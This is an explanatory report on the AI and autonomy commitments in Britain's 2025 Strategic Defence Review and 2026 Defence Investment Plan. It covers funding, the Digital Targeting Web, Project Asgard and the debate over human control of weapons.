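# AI and autonomy in the Starmer government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review

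## What the review proposed for AI and autonomy, and what was funded

*The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) is a ten-year plan for Britain's armed forces. Prime Minister Keir Starmer commissioned it in July 2024, three reviewers from outside government led it, and the UK government published it on 2 June 2025. The government accepted all 62 of its recommendations. One is a shift towards greater use of autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI), which the reviewers called "an immediate priority" for the conventional (non-nuclear) forces. The government set out the funding a year later in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), a four-year spending plan published on 30 June 2026. Starmer had announced his resignation eight days earlier, and the government of his successor, Andy Burnham, is now carrying out the programme.

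Starmer launched the review within two weeks of the general election and had John Healey, his defence secretary, oversee it, as the government announced in *The Strategic Defence Review* (2024). It was the first British defence review led by outsiders: George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert who had served in the White House. Healey wrote that the arrangement was meant "to break old thinking". The three received over 8,000 written responses and worked within a defence budget of 2.5% of GDP from 2027 and an ambition of 3% in the 2030s.

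AI here means software that does work usually needing human judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage or drafting a plan for a commander. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out some tasks without a person directing each step. The two overlap, but either can exist without the other. A program that sorts intelligence reports for an analyst is AI but doesn't control a machine, and an aircraft can hold its course and height using control software that few people would call AI. "Uncrewed" is a looser term, meaning only that nobody is on board; a pilot on the ground may be flying the aircraft throughout. Official spending totals combine all three, which makes them harder to interpret.

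### The case for a different way of fighting

The Strategic Defence Review starts from the war in Ukraine and argues that cheap, commercially available equipment has spread to many more states and armed groups, and that low-cost weapons can now damage or exhaust expensive ones. The number of soldiers, ships and tanks is therefore a poorer measure of military strength than it used to be. Strength now depends on how well a force connects its equipment and how fast it can replace that equipment with something better. Armed forces that change more slowly than technology "quickly risk becoming obsolete". Britain was badly placed to keep up, because innovation cycles ran to days and weeks while the Ministry of Defence (MOD) took an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20m.

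The reviewers concluded from this that AI and autonomy would bring "greater accuracy, lethality, and cheaper capabilities". They cited Ukraine as an example but gave no figures for the gain in accuracy or the saving. The point about quantity has better evidence. A UK government press release of June 2026, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, put Ukraine's use of drones at roughly 200,000 a month. But lessons from Ukraine may not fully apply to Britain. Dan Jarvis, who had replaced Healey as defence secretary a couple of weeks earlier, conceded this when he presented the spending plan to Parliament. He said in *Defence Investment Plan* that Britain should learn from Ukraine but that "we are not Ukraine", since Britain is a nuclear power and a member of NATO, with forces deployed from the Arctic to the Middle East.

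The reviewers described networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous equipment "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". But for Project ASGARD, the Army's system for finding and striking targets, they promised only "machine-speed decision support", which leaves the decision to someone else. They did not reconcile the two descriptions, and the difference bears directly on British policy about human control of weapons.

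The Strategic Defence Review was more cautious about replacing people than its language of transformation suggests. It said the number of full-time personnel should not fall. The Army would still need armoured vehicles and attack helicopters to take and hold ground, and a crewed jet would stay at the centre of the air force until AI and autonomy "reach the necessary levels of capability and trust".

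Some readers doubted that the ideas were new. *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, published by the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, called the review "strong on rhetoric" and likened its future concepts to a rediscovery of the "Revolution in Military Affairs", the thesis, popular in the 1990s, that sensors, networks and precision weapons would transform war. The objection has some force against the review's talk of networks, but less against its case for cheap drones in very large numbers, which draws more on the war in Ukraine than on 1990s thinking.

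### What Starmer and Healey said

The phrases "immediate priority" and "machine-speed" are the reviewers' words. Starmer's introduction to the review does not mention AI, drones or autonomy. He wrote of innovation "at a wartime pace" and of warfare transformed on the battlefields of Ukraine, and at greater length about industry and jobs. Healey's foreword sets out a vision of "drones, AI, and autonomy complementing the 'heavy metal' of tanks and artillery", and claims that drones were now killing more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery. In the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement* to Parliament, he said the war in Ukraine showed that armed forces are only as strong as the industry behind them.

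Starmer briefly mentioned AI when he launched the review at the Govan shipyard in Glasgow on the day it was published. In his speech, which the UK government published as *PM's remarks on the Strategic Defence Review* (2025), he said that Britain would become the fastest innovator in NATO and that this "doesn't mean replacing people or hardware". He said drones, destroyers, AI and aircraft would work together and create an Army "ten times more lethal by 2035".

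A year later Starmer launched the spending plan at a British defence firm. In the UK government's accompanying statement, he called the money for drones a "game-changing investment" that would give the forces "the cutting-edge capabilities they need to deter evolving threats", and also talked about British innovation, industry and jobs. He again did not mention AI in those remarks. His public case for the policy was mostly about readiness for war and economic growth, though that does not mean he was indifferent to AI.

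### The commitments, one by one

The table sets the review's main proposals from 2025 beside the funding and dates the government gave in June 2026. The sums cover the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

| Proposal in the review | Money in the plan | Deadline | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Defence AI Investment Fund | £100m, through Taskforce RAID | None | Taskforce announced in June 2026 |
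| Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310m | Initial operation by February 2026 | Opened in Swindon in June 2026 |
| UK Defence Innovation, at least £400m a year | £1.6bn | December 2025 | Launched in July 2025 |
| At least 10% of equipment procurement on novel technology | About £11bn | Every year | 12% planned for 2026–27, rising to 16% |
| Tenfold increase in the Army's lethality | Over £20bn | 2035, in Starmer's speech | Early version of ASGARD in use in Estonia |
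| Autonomous vessels | At least £1.3bn for the "hybrid" fleet | High numbers of autonomous systems within five years | First large vessels due by 2030 |
| Autonomous jets | £300m | As above | Demonstrator due to fly by 2030 |

The AI fund was smaller and narrower than readers of the review might have expected. The reviewers asked for protected money to speed up the use of AI "across Defence", without naming a sum. In the plan, the UK government uses the name "AI investment fund" for Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), a team reporting directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Its sole purpose is to give fighting forces an advantage. It will work in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: automating military planning, running swarms of uncrewed systems, combining intelligence from many sources, and interpreting radio and radar signals when an enemy is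 jamming them. The taskforce will receive £100m, or £25m a year, compared with a departmental budget of £68.3bn for 2026–27.

It is harder to tell whether the Uncrewed Systems Centre met its deadline. The reviewers asked for an "initial operating capability", the point at which an organisation can do a first useful part of its job, by February 2026. Jarvis opened the site in June. A team may have started work earlier, but the government's announcements that month give no start date, so the opening alone doesn't show whether the centre was late. As well as testing, the centre will set common technical standards for drones across the three services and models for assurance, the testing and documentation that show a system does what it should.

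The proposal for UK Defence Innovation, the agency that buys new technology from commercial firms, was the most clearly carried out. The agency launched on 1 July 2025, five months before the date the reviewers set, and the government expected it to be fully operational on 1 July 2026. Its budget is £400m in each of the four years, the minimum the reviewers set, with no increase for inflation.

Whether the UK government meets its 10% target in 2026–27 depends on spending it labels "Other". This category makes up £910m of the £2.1bn that the government counts as novel technology that year. Without it, novel technology's share of equipment procurement falls from 12% to about 7%. Some of the "Other" spending may well be novel (quantum technology, for example, has no category of its own), but an outsider cannot check. By 2029–30 the named categories alone would exceed 10%.

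Nobody outside the MOD can verify the Army's tenfold aim either. In footnotes, the review defined lethality as "disruptive and destructive force" and used a conventional armoured brigade as the baseline, but neither note gave a unit of measurement. The review separately recommended that the MOD establish metrics for lethality, which implies that it lacked adequate ones when ministers adopted the number. Measuring speed, range, targets destroyed or cost per target would produce different results.

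The reviewers thought the Army would probably need a "20-40-40" mix of equipment. Crewed platforms would be 20% of the mix and would control another 40%, the reusable platforms such as surveillance drones. The last 40% would be single-use items. These include shells, rockets and missiles as well as one-way attack drones, so drones would make up less than 80% of the mix.

The first deliveries at sea and in the air are mostly prototypes. The Navy aims to have a prototype uncrewed missile vessel and extra-large uncrewed submarines in service by 2030. The air force should have a flying demonstrator of its autonomous jets, which would fly alongside crewed fighters, by about the same date. The Army may have usable equipment sooner, with up to 24 surveillance drones by 2029 under Project CORVUS and up to 24 armed autonomous drones to accompany Apache helicopters by 2030 under Project NYX. The reviewers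 wanted "high numbers" within five years. Whether the plan achieves this depends largely on how one counts the cheap, expendable drones, for which it gives budgets but no quantities.

Several smaller deadlines fell in the same period. A faster procurement system, with separate routes for large platforms, upgrades and commercial technology, was due by March 2026, and the MOD launched it in April. A group of "Digital Warfighters", specialists in data, AI and drones who would deploy alongside ordinary troops, was due by July 2026. At the end of June, the government said work to set it up was "already underway".

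### Where the £5bn goes

The Defence Investment Plan sets out "over £5bn" for autonomous systems across four years, which the government calls Britain's largest ever investment in drones. The items with published prices add up to roughly £4.8bn. Three more have no published price: the Uncrewed Systems Taskforce (a new team meant to field equipment in weeks), the payloads for underwater drones that Britain is developing with Australia and the United States, and a drone testing area in Canada.

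Some of this money continues existing work or pays for equipment other than drones. The largest item, the £1.3bn for the hybrid fleet, also covers a future class of warship, the Common Combat Vessel, which is to control the uncrewed vessels around it. The second-largest is £1.1bn for the next phase of an existing joint programme with France to hunt sea mines with autonomous equipment. Spending on what most people would call attack drones is much smaller, with at least £210m for long-range one-way weapons and £400m for inexpensive, expendable systems for the Army, the commandos and special forces.

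Ministers had already announced £4bn for autonomous systems in June 2025. The government's itemised account of the £5bn does not compare the two figures, so it gives no basis for adding them or for treating the £1bn difference as new money. The safest reading is that £5bn is the current total for the four years to 2029–30, including programmes that were running before the review.

AI is harder still to price. In its chapter on AI the government lists four specific investments:

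- £100m for Taskforce RAID
- £100m for Project FRONTIER and related work, which supplies software to support decisions
- £80m for AI tools to help Army commanders
- £20m for AI to process underwater surveillance data

That makes £300m, or about 0.1% of the £298bn defence budget over the period. Jarvis also told Parliament about £115m to strengthen defences against threats from AI. Yet under novel technology, the same plan lists about £3.6bn for "AI and autonomy" together, because much of the AI will be built into other systems, such as an autonomous jet, an air defence network, or the Digital Targeting Web, the planned system for linking sensors to weapons. The £300m and £3.6bn figures are both defensible, but they measure different things, and adding them would count some of the money twice. Project NYX's £220m similarly appears in both the £5bn for autonomy and the Army's equipment budget.

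Spending on "AI and autonomy" is due to rise from £380m in 2026–27 to £1.3bn in 2029–30. About 70% of the four-year total falls in the last two years, which is the part of the budget most exposed to a change of minister or an overrun elsewhere.

### The delay, and the argument over money

Healey had promised that the plan would be complete in autumn 2025, but the government did not publish it until 30 June 2026. The deadlines for the drone centre and the procurement reform passed before the government published the budget meant to pay for them. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on armed drones, described the plan as "long-delayed". The delay also affected companies, and Jarvis acknowledged to Parliament that recent months had not been easy for industry.

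The most telling criticism came from Healey, who had overseen the review and accepted its recommendations, but resigned as defence secretary that June. Jarvis recalled that Healey had explained to Parliament why he "could not support an earlier version of the Plan". Other critics thought that even the final version fell well short. *Self-flying jets, drones, no-crew subs* (2026), an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, contrasted Starmer's promise of "cutting-edge capabilities" with the view that Britain must spend far more on defence.

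Jarvis replied that the plan had changed. He said it now contained £15bn more than the previous year's spending settlement, including £1.5bn secured in his first fortnight. He had also moved a further £1bn within the plan towards the way "war is waged today". Defence spending would rise by 27% in real terms between 2023–24 and 2029–30. The government also blamed what it had inherited, saying that 47 of 49 major projects had been late or over budget when it took office.

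These increases are substantial, and ministers can no longer fairly be accused of adopting the review without paying for it. But they are weaker evidence of funding for AI and autonomy, because by Jarvis's own account most of the extra £15bn is for day-to-day costs such as training and keeping ships and aircraft available. The plan also depends on £10.7bn of efficiency savings by 2030, over a third of it from procurement and the supply chain. If those savings fall short, the MOD will have to cut spending elsewhere, and new programmes with small contracts are easier to cut than half-built submarines. The first public test will be the MOD's report to Parliament on delivery, due by July 2027.

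### The programme under Burnham

Drone Wars UK recorded that by the start of September Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis, becoming the third defence secretary since the beginning of the summer. The new government kept the policy, and in October Cole and Wilkinson (2026) judged in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that it had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI.

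The government has continued this work partly through deals with other countries. In August 2026 it reached an agreement with Ukraine on the country's Avengers AI Labs, and in September it agreed an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. Both fit the June plan, in which ministers promised new industrial partnerships with Ukrainian firms and described the United States as Britain's closest defence ally.

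They fit less easily with another promise in the same plan, that Britain would own the "sovereign technologies" it needs, including AI and autonomy. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) argues that American defence technology is the most advanced available but comes "at the expense of sovereignty". Tinline thinks Britain can develop its own without giving up the alliance. The government is putting some money into doing so. On 2 December 2026, it announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

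## The Digital Targeting Web: how it is meant to work

Much of what the reviewers hoped to gain from AI depends on one project, the Digital Targeting Web. They asked the MOD to deliver it in 2027, with a first usable version (a "minimum viable product") in 2026. It would connect the sensors that detect a target to the people and software ("deciders") that judge the target and choose a response, and then to the "effectors" that carry out the response, such as missiles, drones or cyber operations. A commander could then respond to a threat with the best-placed effector, regardless of which service owns it.

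POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes the Digital Targeting Web as a series of interconnected systems. Early official descriptions suggested a single system. Rozouvan (2025), in *UK SDR 2025*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, reported an official's account of a cloud-based data system managed by AI. The forces are already building several of the systems POST describes. The air force's NEXUS passes information between aircraft and ground units, the Navy's Maritime Fighting Web links ships with drones, and the Army has Project Asgard. These systems all rely on the Digital Backbone, a separate MOD programme that brings together 11 sets of digital services, including networks and cloud storage. The web will therefore come into use in stages, and a delay to one service can hold back the others.

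Ukraine already runs something comparable. Its digital ministry says its DELTA system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. But nobody has built the full version. In August 2026, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, called the seamless connection of any sensor to any effector "more a guiding vision than an operational reality", even after the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

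### One attack, from detection to assessment

POST illustrates the idea with an invented attack. A Royal Navy ship detects several enemy drones approaching a British base on an island. It destroys some, but others get past it. The ship's data go automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences.

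POST describes this in a few lines. The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which lists problems the MOD wants industry to help solve, gives a better idea of what software would have to do between the ship and the jet, and where the chain could fail.

The data must first leave the ship, and may have to cross between classification levels and between networks that weren't designed to connect. The ship's own radar track may be fairly easy to share, while a position from an ally's satellite may come with restrictions on who can see it. Software would apply those restrictions automatically and send the most urgent data first when the connection is poor. An enemy would try to jam the link. Under the MOD's approach, a unit that loses contact would store its data and forward them later, which preserves the record but does little for a base that is about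 to be attacked. A late track can also mislead the headquarters by showing where the drones used to be.

Software at the headquarters then merges the data into one picture. The ship, a satellite and a radar at the base may all have detected the same drone, and the software must match their reports to a single object. This is difficult when each system records position, time and type of object differently. If two clocks disagree by a few seconds, one fast-moving drone can appear as two. The MOD is asking for a common time reference and for software that translates between formats, because it does not want to force a single format on everyone.

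The picture may also contain airliners, birds and friendly aircraft. AI would search it for likely targets, checking objects against a master catalogue, and show them to staff. A mistake at this stage could kill the wrong people. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of AI targeting in general, attributes errors to faulty sensors and mislabelled data. Sharing can make such an error worse, since one wrong label from the ship could reach every screen on the network. The MOD wants users to be able to trace information to its source, which would at least let someone check the label.

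Next, machine learning would rank the drones by the risk they pose and by the commander's objectives, while AI redirected surveillance aircraft to keep them in view. Dstl, the government's defence laboratory, has already written algorithms that create and allocate sensor tasks as targets appear, and has demonstrated the concept at a NATO exercise. The quality of the ranking would depend on the data, so if the ship reported its kills late, drones it had already destroyed could stay at the top of the list.

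The system would then match each remaining drone to a weapon. In the island case, it would choose between the jet and the base's air defences based on distance, readiness and what each can hit. Out-of-date information about the jet's fuel or missiles would make the match unreliable. The best choice might be an ally's aircraft that cannot read the British message, so the MOD wants to use NATO standards to send targeting data directly to allied weapons.

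In POST's account, people at the headquarters approve the attack. The Challenge Book likewise requires humans to stay "in the loop", so that the system cannot attack until a person approves. But the drones determine how long that person has to decide, and someone with only seconds may have little information beyond the software's summary.

The jet attacks, and sensors check what it hit. The Challenge Book names assessment as the last stage of targeting but devotes none of its 18 areas of focus to it. Secrecy may explain the gap, since the MOD says classification limited what it could publish. The gap still matters, because assessment is how a headquarters learns that a drone has survived or that the software picked the wrong target.

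In October 2025 RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* reported that work appeared to focus on deliberate targeting, which means strikes that staff plan in advance. The MOD may therefore deliver this before it can use the web against a sudden drone attack. Because staff have hours or days to prepare a planned strike, a jammed link does less damage than it would in a sudden attack, though outdated intelligence about who is inside a building may do more.

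### The six problems put to industry

The Ministry of Defence published the Challenge Book on 20 March 2026 and planned to revise it every quarter. It sets out six problems:

1. Sharing data securely between scattered and separate systems
2. Combining the data into useful information
3. Turning information into faster decisions
4. Running the services at "the edge", meaning with deployed units
5. Upgrading the web, and connecting it to other systems, quickly
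6. Giving people the skills, training and tools to use it

Deployed units have limited computing power and may lose contact with cloud services. The Ministry of Defence wants the web to "gracefully degrade" in those conditions, keeping its most important functions running and catching up when the connection returns. The Royal Navy would need this in the far north, where satellite coverage is thin and distances are long.

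The web would change constantly as firms added AI models, sensors and weapons, and any change could make it unsafe or unlawful. The MOD wants to replace slow, document-heavy reviews with continuous automated ones, so that the official responsible can see what new risk an update brings. It also asks industry how to test and assure the models it will use, which suggests that it had no settled method of its own in March 2026.

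One of the book's nine guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". Designers should start with automated processes running at machine speed and then show that those processes deserve trust. They should write policies as code so that software enforces them, make outputs explainable, and keep logs that nobody can alter. A more cautious buyer would have asked for proof first and automated only what passed. The principle still requires proof, and the logs would help investigators after a strike that goes wrong. But the book sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of false identifications, so a supplier cannot tell from it how much proof is enough. UK Defence Journal reported a related principle from the project's core team, that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo".

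The first case the MOD gave firms to work on concerned how Britain works within NATO's targeting, according to *Introducing the Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book* (2026), a webinar notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

### Project Asgard, the Army's prototype

Asgard is the most advanced publicly known part of the web. It links sensors, AI and weapons so that soldiers can find and strike targets at longer range, an approach the Army calls "recce-strike". The MOD moved very quickly by its usual standards, awarding contracts in January 2025 and deploying a prototype to Estonia four months later for a NATO exercise, Hedgehog. The Defence Investment Plan calls the May exercise Spring Storm and says that Britain sent more than 2,500 Army personnel and 300 vehicles.

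The evidence for what Asgard achieved there is much weaker. In July 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'* called the tests successful and said they had improved precision and cut decision-making time. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said "What took hours, now takes minutes" and that Asgard "helps double our lethality". Neither he nor the MOD gave recorded times, the number of trials, the method of comparison, or how often the system identified the wrong object. Some gain in speed is plausible, since copying a target by hand from one system to another is slow. Outsiders cannot judge the claim about precision without data, and neither the claimed doubling of lethality nor the Army's tenfold aim has a published unit of measurement.

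Soldiers used the system again in May 2026 in Exercise Arrcade Strike. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reported that hundreds of British troops took part and used the targeting web as part of Asgard, but gave no results. The UK government later claimed that Asgard finds targets and strikes "faster than any adversary", but gave no comparison to support this.

The Army had spent about £100m on Asgard over two years by the time of the Defence Investment Plan, which allots the project £370m over the next four. Asgard's next phase moves up to divisions and corps, the Army's largest formations. Computer Weekly reported that the suppliers include Oracle, BT, Faculty AI and Deloitte. Asgard is bought mainly through a scheme for software on the "Decide" part of Army targeting. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* counted 26 companies with contracts under that scheme.

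### The budget and the timetable

The Ministry of Defence first put a figure on the whole web in May 2025, when it promised more than £1bn in *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. The plan of June 2026 allocates £1.8bn to the web over four years and another £5.5bn to the Digital Backbone. Rozouvan calls the £1.8bn "additional", but the plan does not present it as coming on top of the earlier £1bn, so adding the two would be unwise. The UK government itemises only £740m of the £1.8bn, for work that includes targeting, analysis of imagery and maps, more resilient navigation and timing data, and a cloud for secret information.

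RUSI understood in October 2025 that the government had committed to a first version by the end of 2026 and "full operational capability" by the end of 2027. The June 2026 plan puts "full operating capability" among the investments for 2030 to 2035, at least two years later than RUSI understood. The government expects to spend at least £17bn on the web and the backbone together in that period. Ministers can still say in 2027 that they have delivered a web, since the review never specified what had to work by then.

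Part of the first version exists. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin told Janes in March 2026 that the UK Commando Force had tested it in Norway and that an "incremental uplift" would follow by the end of the year.

### RUSI's doubts and the official answer

In a RUSI commentary of October 2025, Noah Sylvia and Laurence Thomson doubted that anyone had the authority to join up the web. They did not question the technology, and thought that most of what the web needed already existed inside the MOD, in separate compartments. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the results but has limited power to compel the Army, Navy and RAF, which each manage their own targeting. The National Armaments Director Group handles technical delivery, and the two organisations' different priorities could easily pull the project in different directions.

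They were also concerned that the web's teams would have no dedicated funding until 2027, the year the web was due, so firms would have to work under existing contracts or in the hope of payment later. Unlike large companies, most small ones cannot afford to do this, which conflicts with the government's wish to buy from new suppliers.

They were also troubled that there was no way to measure success. Officials had told industry that the aim was to increase the "scale, pace and precision" of targeting by 2030, but gave no numbers. Without some measure, the MOD cannot show how much more integrated the web has become. It could measure progress and still keep the flexibility that changing software reasonably needs. For example, it could publish the time from detection to decision in an exercise, along with the rate of mistaken identifications.

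The targeting web depends on a digital backbone, and POST found that plans to deliver it were behind schedule. RUSI noted delays to a new communications network and two apparently missed deadlines for the secret cloud, which it expected to reach full capability soon. Eight months later, the investment plan scheduled only a minimum viable product for "later in 2026". Perhaps most worryingly, RUSI found that the MOD did not have a clear view of its own digital systems, which makes it hard even to list what needs connecting.

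Officials acknowledged to RUSI that the arrangements for running the project were imperfect and said they were willing to change them, but they regarded a decentralised start as essential to meeting the 2027 date. The Challenge Book partly addressed measurement by telling firms to concentrate on work that brings "measurable speed, scale, and precision", but it gave no targets. The June plan then provided a four-year budget and promised to replace "fragmented services and networks" with a single platform.

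In November 2026 RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, also by Sylvia, judged that the project had made significant progress and laid strong foundations, but its recommendations included stronger authority for the project's leaders, clearer funding signals, published technical standards and tests "at realistic scale". RUSI had asked for much the same as the first two a year earlier. It expects NATO's Steadfast Defender exercise in 2027, a large public test, to show whether the web works.

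### Dependence on American software

The American armed forces run much of their targeting on the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. In September 2025 the British government announced its own partnership with Palantir, covering AI for military planning and targeting. Palantir said it would invest up to £1.5bn in Britain and make the country its European headquarters for defence. The MOD agreed to work with the company to identify projects worth up to £750m over five years, but did not place an order for that amount.

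Critics of such deals worry about a foreign "kill switch": in a crisis, a supplier or the government with power over it might cut off software that British commanders rely on. The web is designed to be updated constantly, so a supplier could also make it steadily less useful just by stopping updates. POST makes the broader point that dependence on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy and pose a security risk.

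Phil Tinline, who argued for home-grown technology in a September 2026 Chatham House article, thinks Britain can keep control over whether the web stays switched on. The Ministry of Defence's (MOD) design rules offer some support for this. The MOD wants the web to be modular and under sovereign control, and insists on owning its "ontologies", the definitions software uses to determine what counts as, say, a hostile drone and how it relates to everything else in the data. If Palantir or Oracle owned those definitions, changing supplier would mean rebuilding much of the system. Owning them makes it possible to change supplier, but if a supplier withdrew its software, the MOD would still need a replacement that already worked and people already trained to use it.

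## Human control of weapons: policy, plans and dispute

British policy on human control of weapons comes mainly from the Ministry of Defence's 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks its own targets. People can meet the requirement either by supervising a weapon as it works or by setting its "operational parameters" in advance, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

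A weapon can have a lot of autonomy even when people set its parameters in advance. Suppose a warship's crew sets a gun to fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed, within a certain distance, for the next hour. The gun then selects its own targets and nobody approves each shot, but the crew has decided what it may shoot at. The ministry gave the example of defending a ship against hypersonic weapons, which may require systems that open fire faster than a person could react. It thought insisting on live supervision in such cases could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint".

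Britain's best-known promise on autonomous weapons depends on how it defines them. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in an annex to the paper that the country "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them", meaning weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* uses a wider definition, which covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them "without human intervention". The warship's gun would meet the Red Cross's definition but not Britain's, so Britain could buy many weapons that the Red Cross calls autonomous and still keep its promise.

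Under MOD policy, a designated "duty holder" must accept responsibility for each system, and should refuse unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. The MOD must also review every new weapon for compliance with international humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Given these conditions, Drone Wars UK went too far in calling the British wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness", but it has a point about how the policy would work in practice. The MOD set no general limit on how long a weapon may search, over how large an area, or for what kinds of target. A gun that defends a ship for an hour and a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town all day could both be operating within preset parameters, and the policy leaves the MOD to judge each case separately.

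The MOD added rules on dependable AI in 2024, in JSP 936. In RUSI's August 2026 paper on European targeting, Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill found that targeting policy still rests on older documents. A senior policymaker told them the policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. The three researchers thought it was too early to be sure that existing policy was sufficient, because the MOD had no central view of what targeting would look like once the Digital Targeting Web was mature.

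### Two documents from March 2026

Within one month, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) gave industry two different descriptions of the human role in the digital targeting web. The MOD wrote in its Challenge Book that "humans need to remain in the loop". Slides for an industry day, quoted by RUSI, listed "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle of the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise.

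Both can be true if they refer to different steps. Software could move and merge the data by default, with people stepping in when something goes wrong, while an officer still approves the strike. The scenarios in the Challenge Book mostly fit this reading. In one, allies' systems share data automatically. In another, "Human operators validate AI outputs" and make sure an attack complies with the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may use their weapons.

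"Human by exception" does not exclude the approval step. Applied there, it would mean that the system attacks unless somebody objects. The Challenge Book does little to clarify this, because its sentence about the loop describes humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this leaves the decisions to the machine. The sentence was probably meant to say that AI should do the augmenting, as the scenario with human validation suggests, but the wording should be clear on this point.

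People could also drop out of the process without anyone deciding that they should. RUSI described how a drone might inspect something that a satellite had detected and instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit, with "no human involvement in the kill chain" (the steps from detection to attack). That assumes the artillery fires without checking, but even if soldiers operate the guns, a set of coordinates gives them very little to check.

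RUSI also found that the people who will use the web often lack a shared understanding of how it will change their jobs, including how much of the work it will automate. The two documents most plausibly differ because the MOD hasn't settled the question. The Challenge Book is stricter than the 2022 policy, since it calls for a person in the loop where the policy would allow preset parameters. But it is a list of problems for suppliers and does not bind commanders.

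### The case for speed

Some attacks come too quickly for a human to approve the response. For more than 20 years, automatic air defences have reacted to incoming threats faster than a human operator can, according to POST, which cited an estimate that 89 countries use them. Britain operates one called Phalanx. These systems are a good precedent for letting a machine fire in defence when a ship would otherwise be lost, but a weaker one for attacks on land, where a target may be harder to tell from its surroundings and often poses no immediate threat.

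Practitioners frequently argued to RUSI that, because Britain's opponents do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules, slowing British operations to apply them creates an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. The danger to British soldiers is real. The Army wants one of its brigades to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. One such army, the 6th, recently had 170 drone crews, and every hour that a crew goes unfound it can kill more people. But MOD policy is always to comply with international law, even when the enemy doesn't. Practitioners can reasonably use this argument to call for quicker checks, but not to drop the checks the law requires.

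*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by the JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues that NATO should go further and train commanders, lawyers and politicians to be comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Highly automated operations would take place at the tactical level, while strategic targeting would stay under central control. British policy might permit some of this, depending on whether a person had set the parameters and how tight they were.

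There is also a humanitarian case for AI. Software can process far more data about each target than a staff officer can, which could make identification more certain and estimates of civilian harm more accurate. The UK Ministry of Defence suggested in 2022 that not using AI might sometimes be unethical. RUSI accepted this in theory but called the vision "elusive", partly because it depends on keeping and improving safeguards while the software introduces new weaknesses. Greater accuracy is not an argument for removing people. The ministry wrote in the same 2022 paper that systems could become very fast and accurate without handing "problematic levels of discretion or judgement to the AI", and that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable.

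### Evidence from Iran and Gaza

The United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. They carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, according to some reports. RUSI judged that this scale was possible only because the attackers had combined decades of data from many sources. The campaign killed over 2,000 civilians. Strikes on a school in Minab reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

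*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by Drone Wars UK, treats the attack as a warning about AI targeting. It quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and that they finished in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. RUSI noted that human error had been blamed for Minab. The two accounts are compatible, since a person may have made the mistake because the schedule left too little time to check.

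The software's effect is hard to isolate because the Pentagon had also cut its offices for protecting civilians. Scholars disagree about Gaza for a similar reason. Some argue that the Israeli military already tolerated a high level of harm to Palestinian civilians, and that its use of algorithms reflects this. Others think such systems carry risks whoever uses them. RUSI found little detailed public data on whether the checks in recent campaigns were sufficient. If an armed force's habits matter most, Britain has reason to examine those of its own forces. The MOD has recently acknowledged vulnerabilities in its policies for limiting civilian harm.

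At the time of the paper, RUSI judged that neither the war in Iran nor the war in Gaza was a strategic victory, despite the historic pace of the strikes.

### How long a review takes

RUSI reported that an unnamed European general spoke of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day. Many of those targets would not be struck, but if one person spent one minute reviewing each of the 3,000, the work would take 50 staff-hours a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take 500 staff-hours, or 63 people.

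A large headquarters could probably find 63 people, so the daily total does not rule out human review. Surges are a bigger problem. Spread evenly over the day, the ten-minute reviews would keep about 21 people busy at a time. If an eighth of the targets arrived in one hour, 63 people would have to work at once to keep up. More than one reviewer per target, or a legal opinion on the difficult ones, would raise these numbers.

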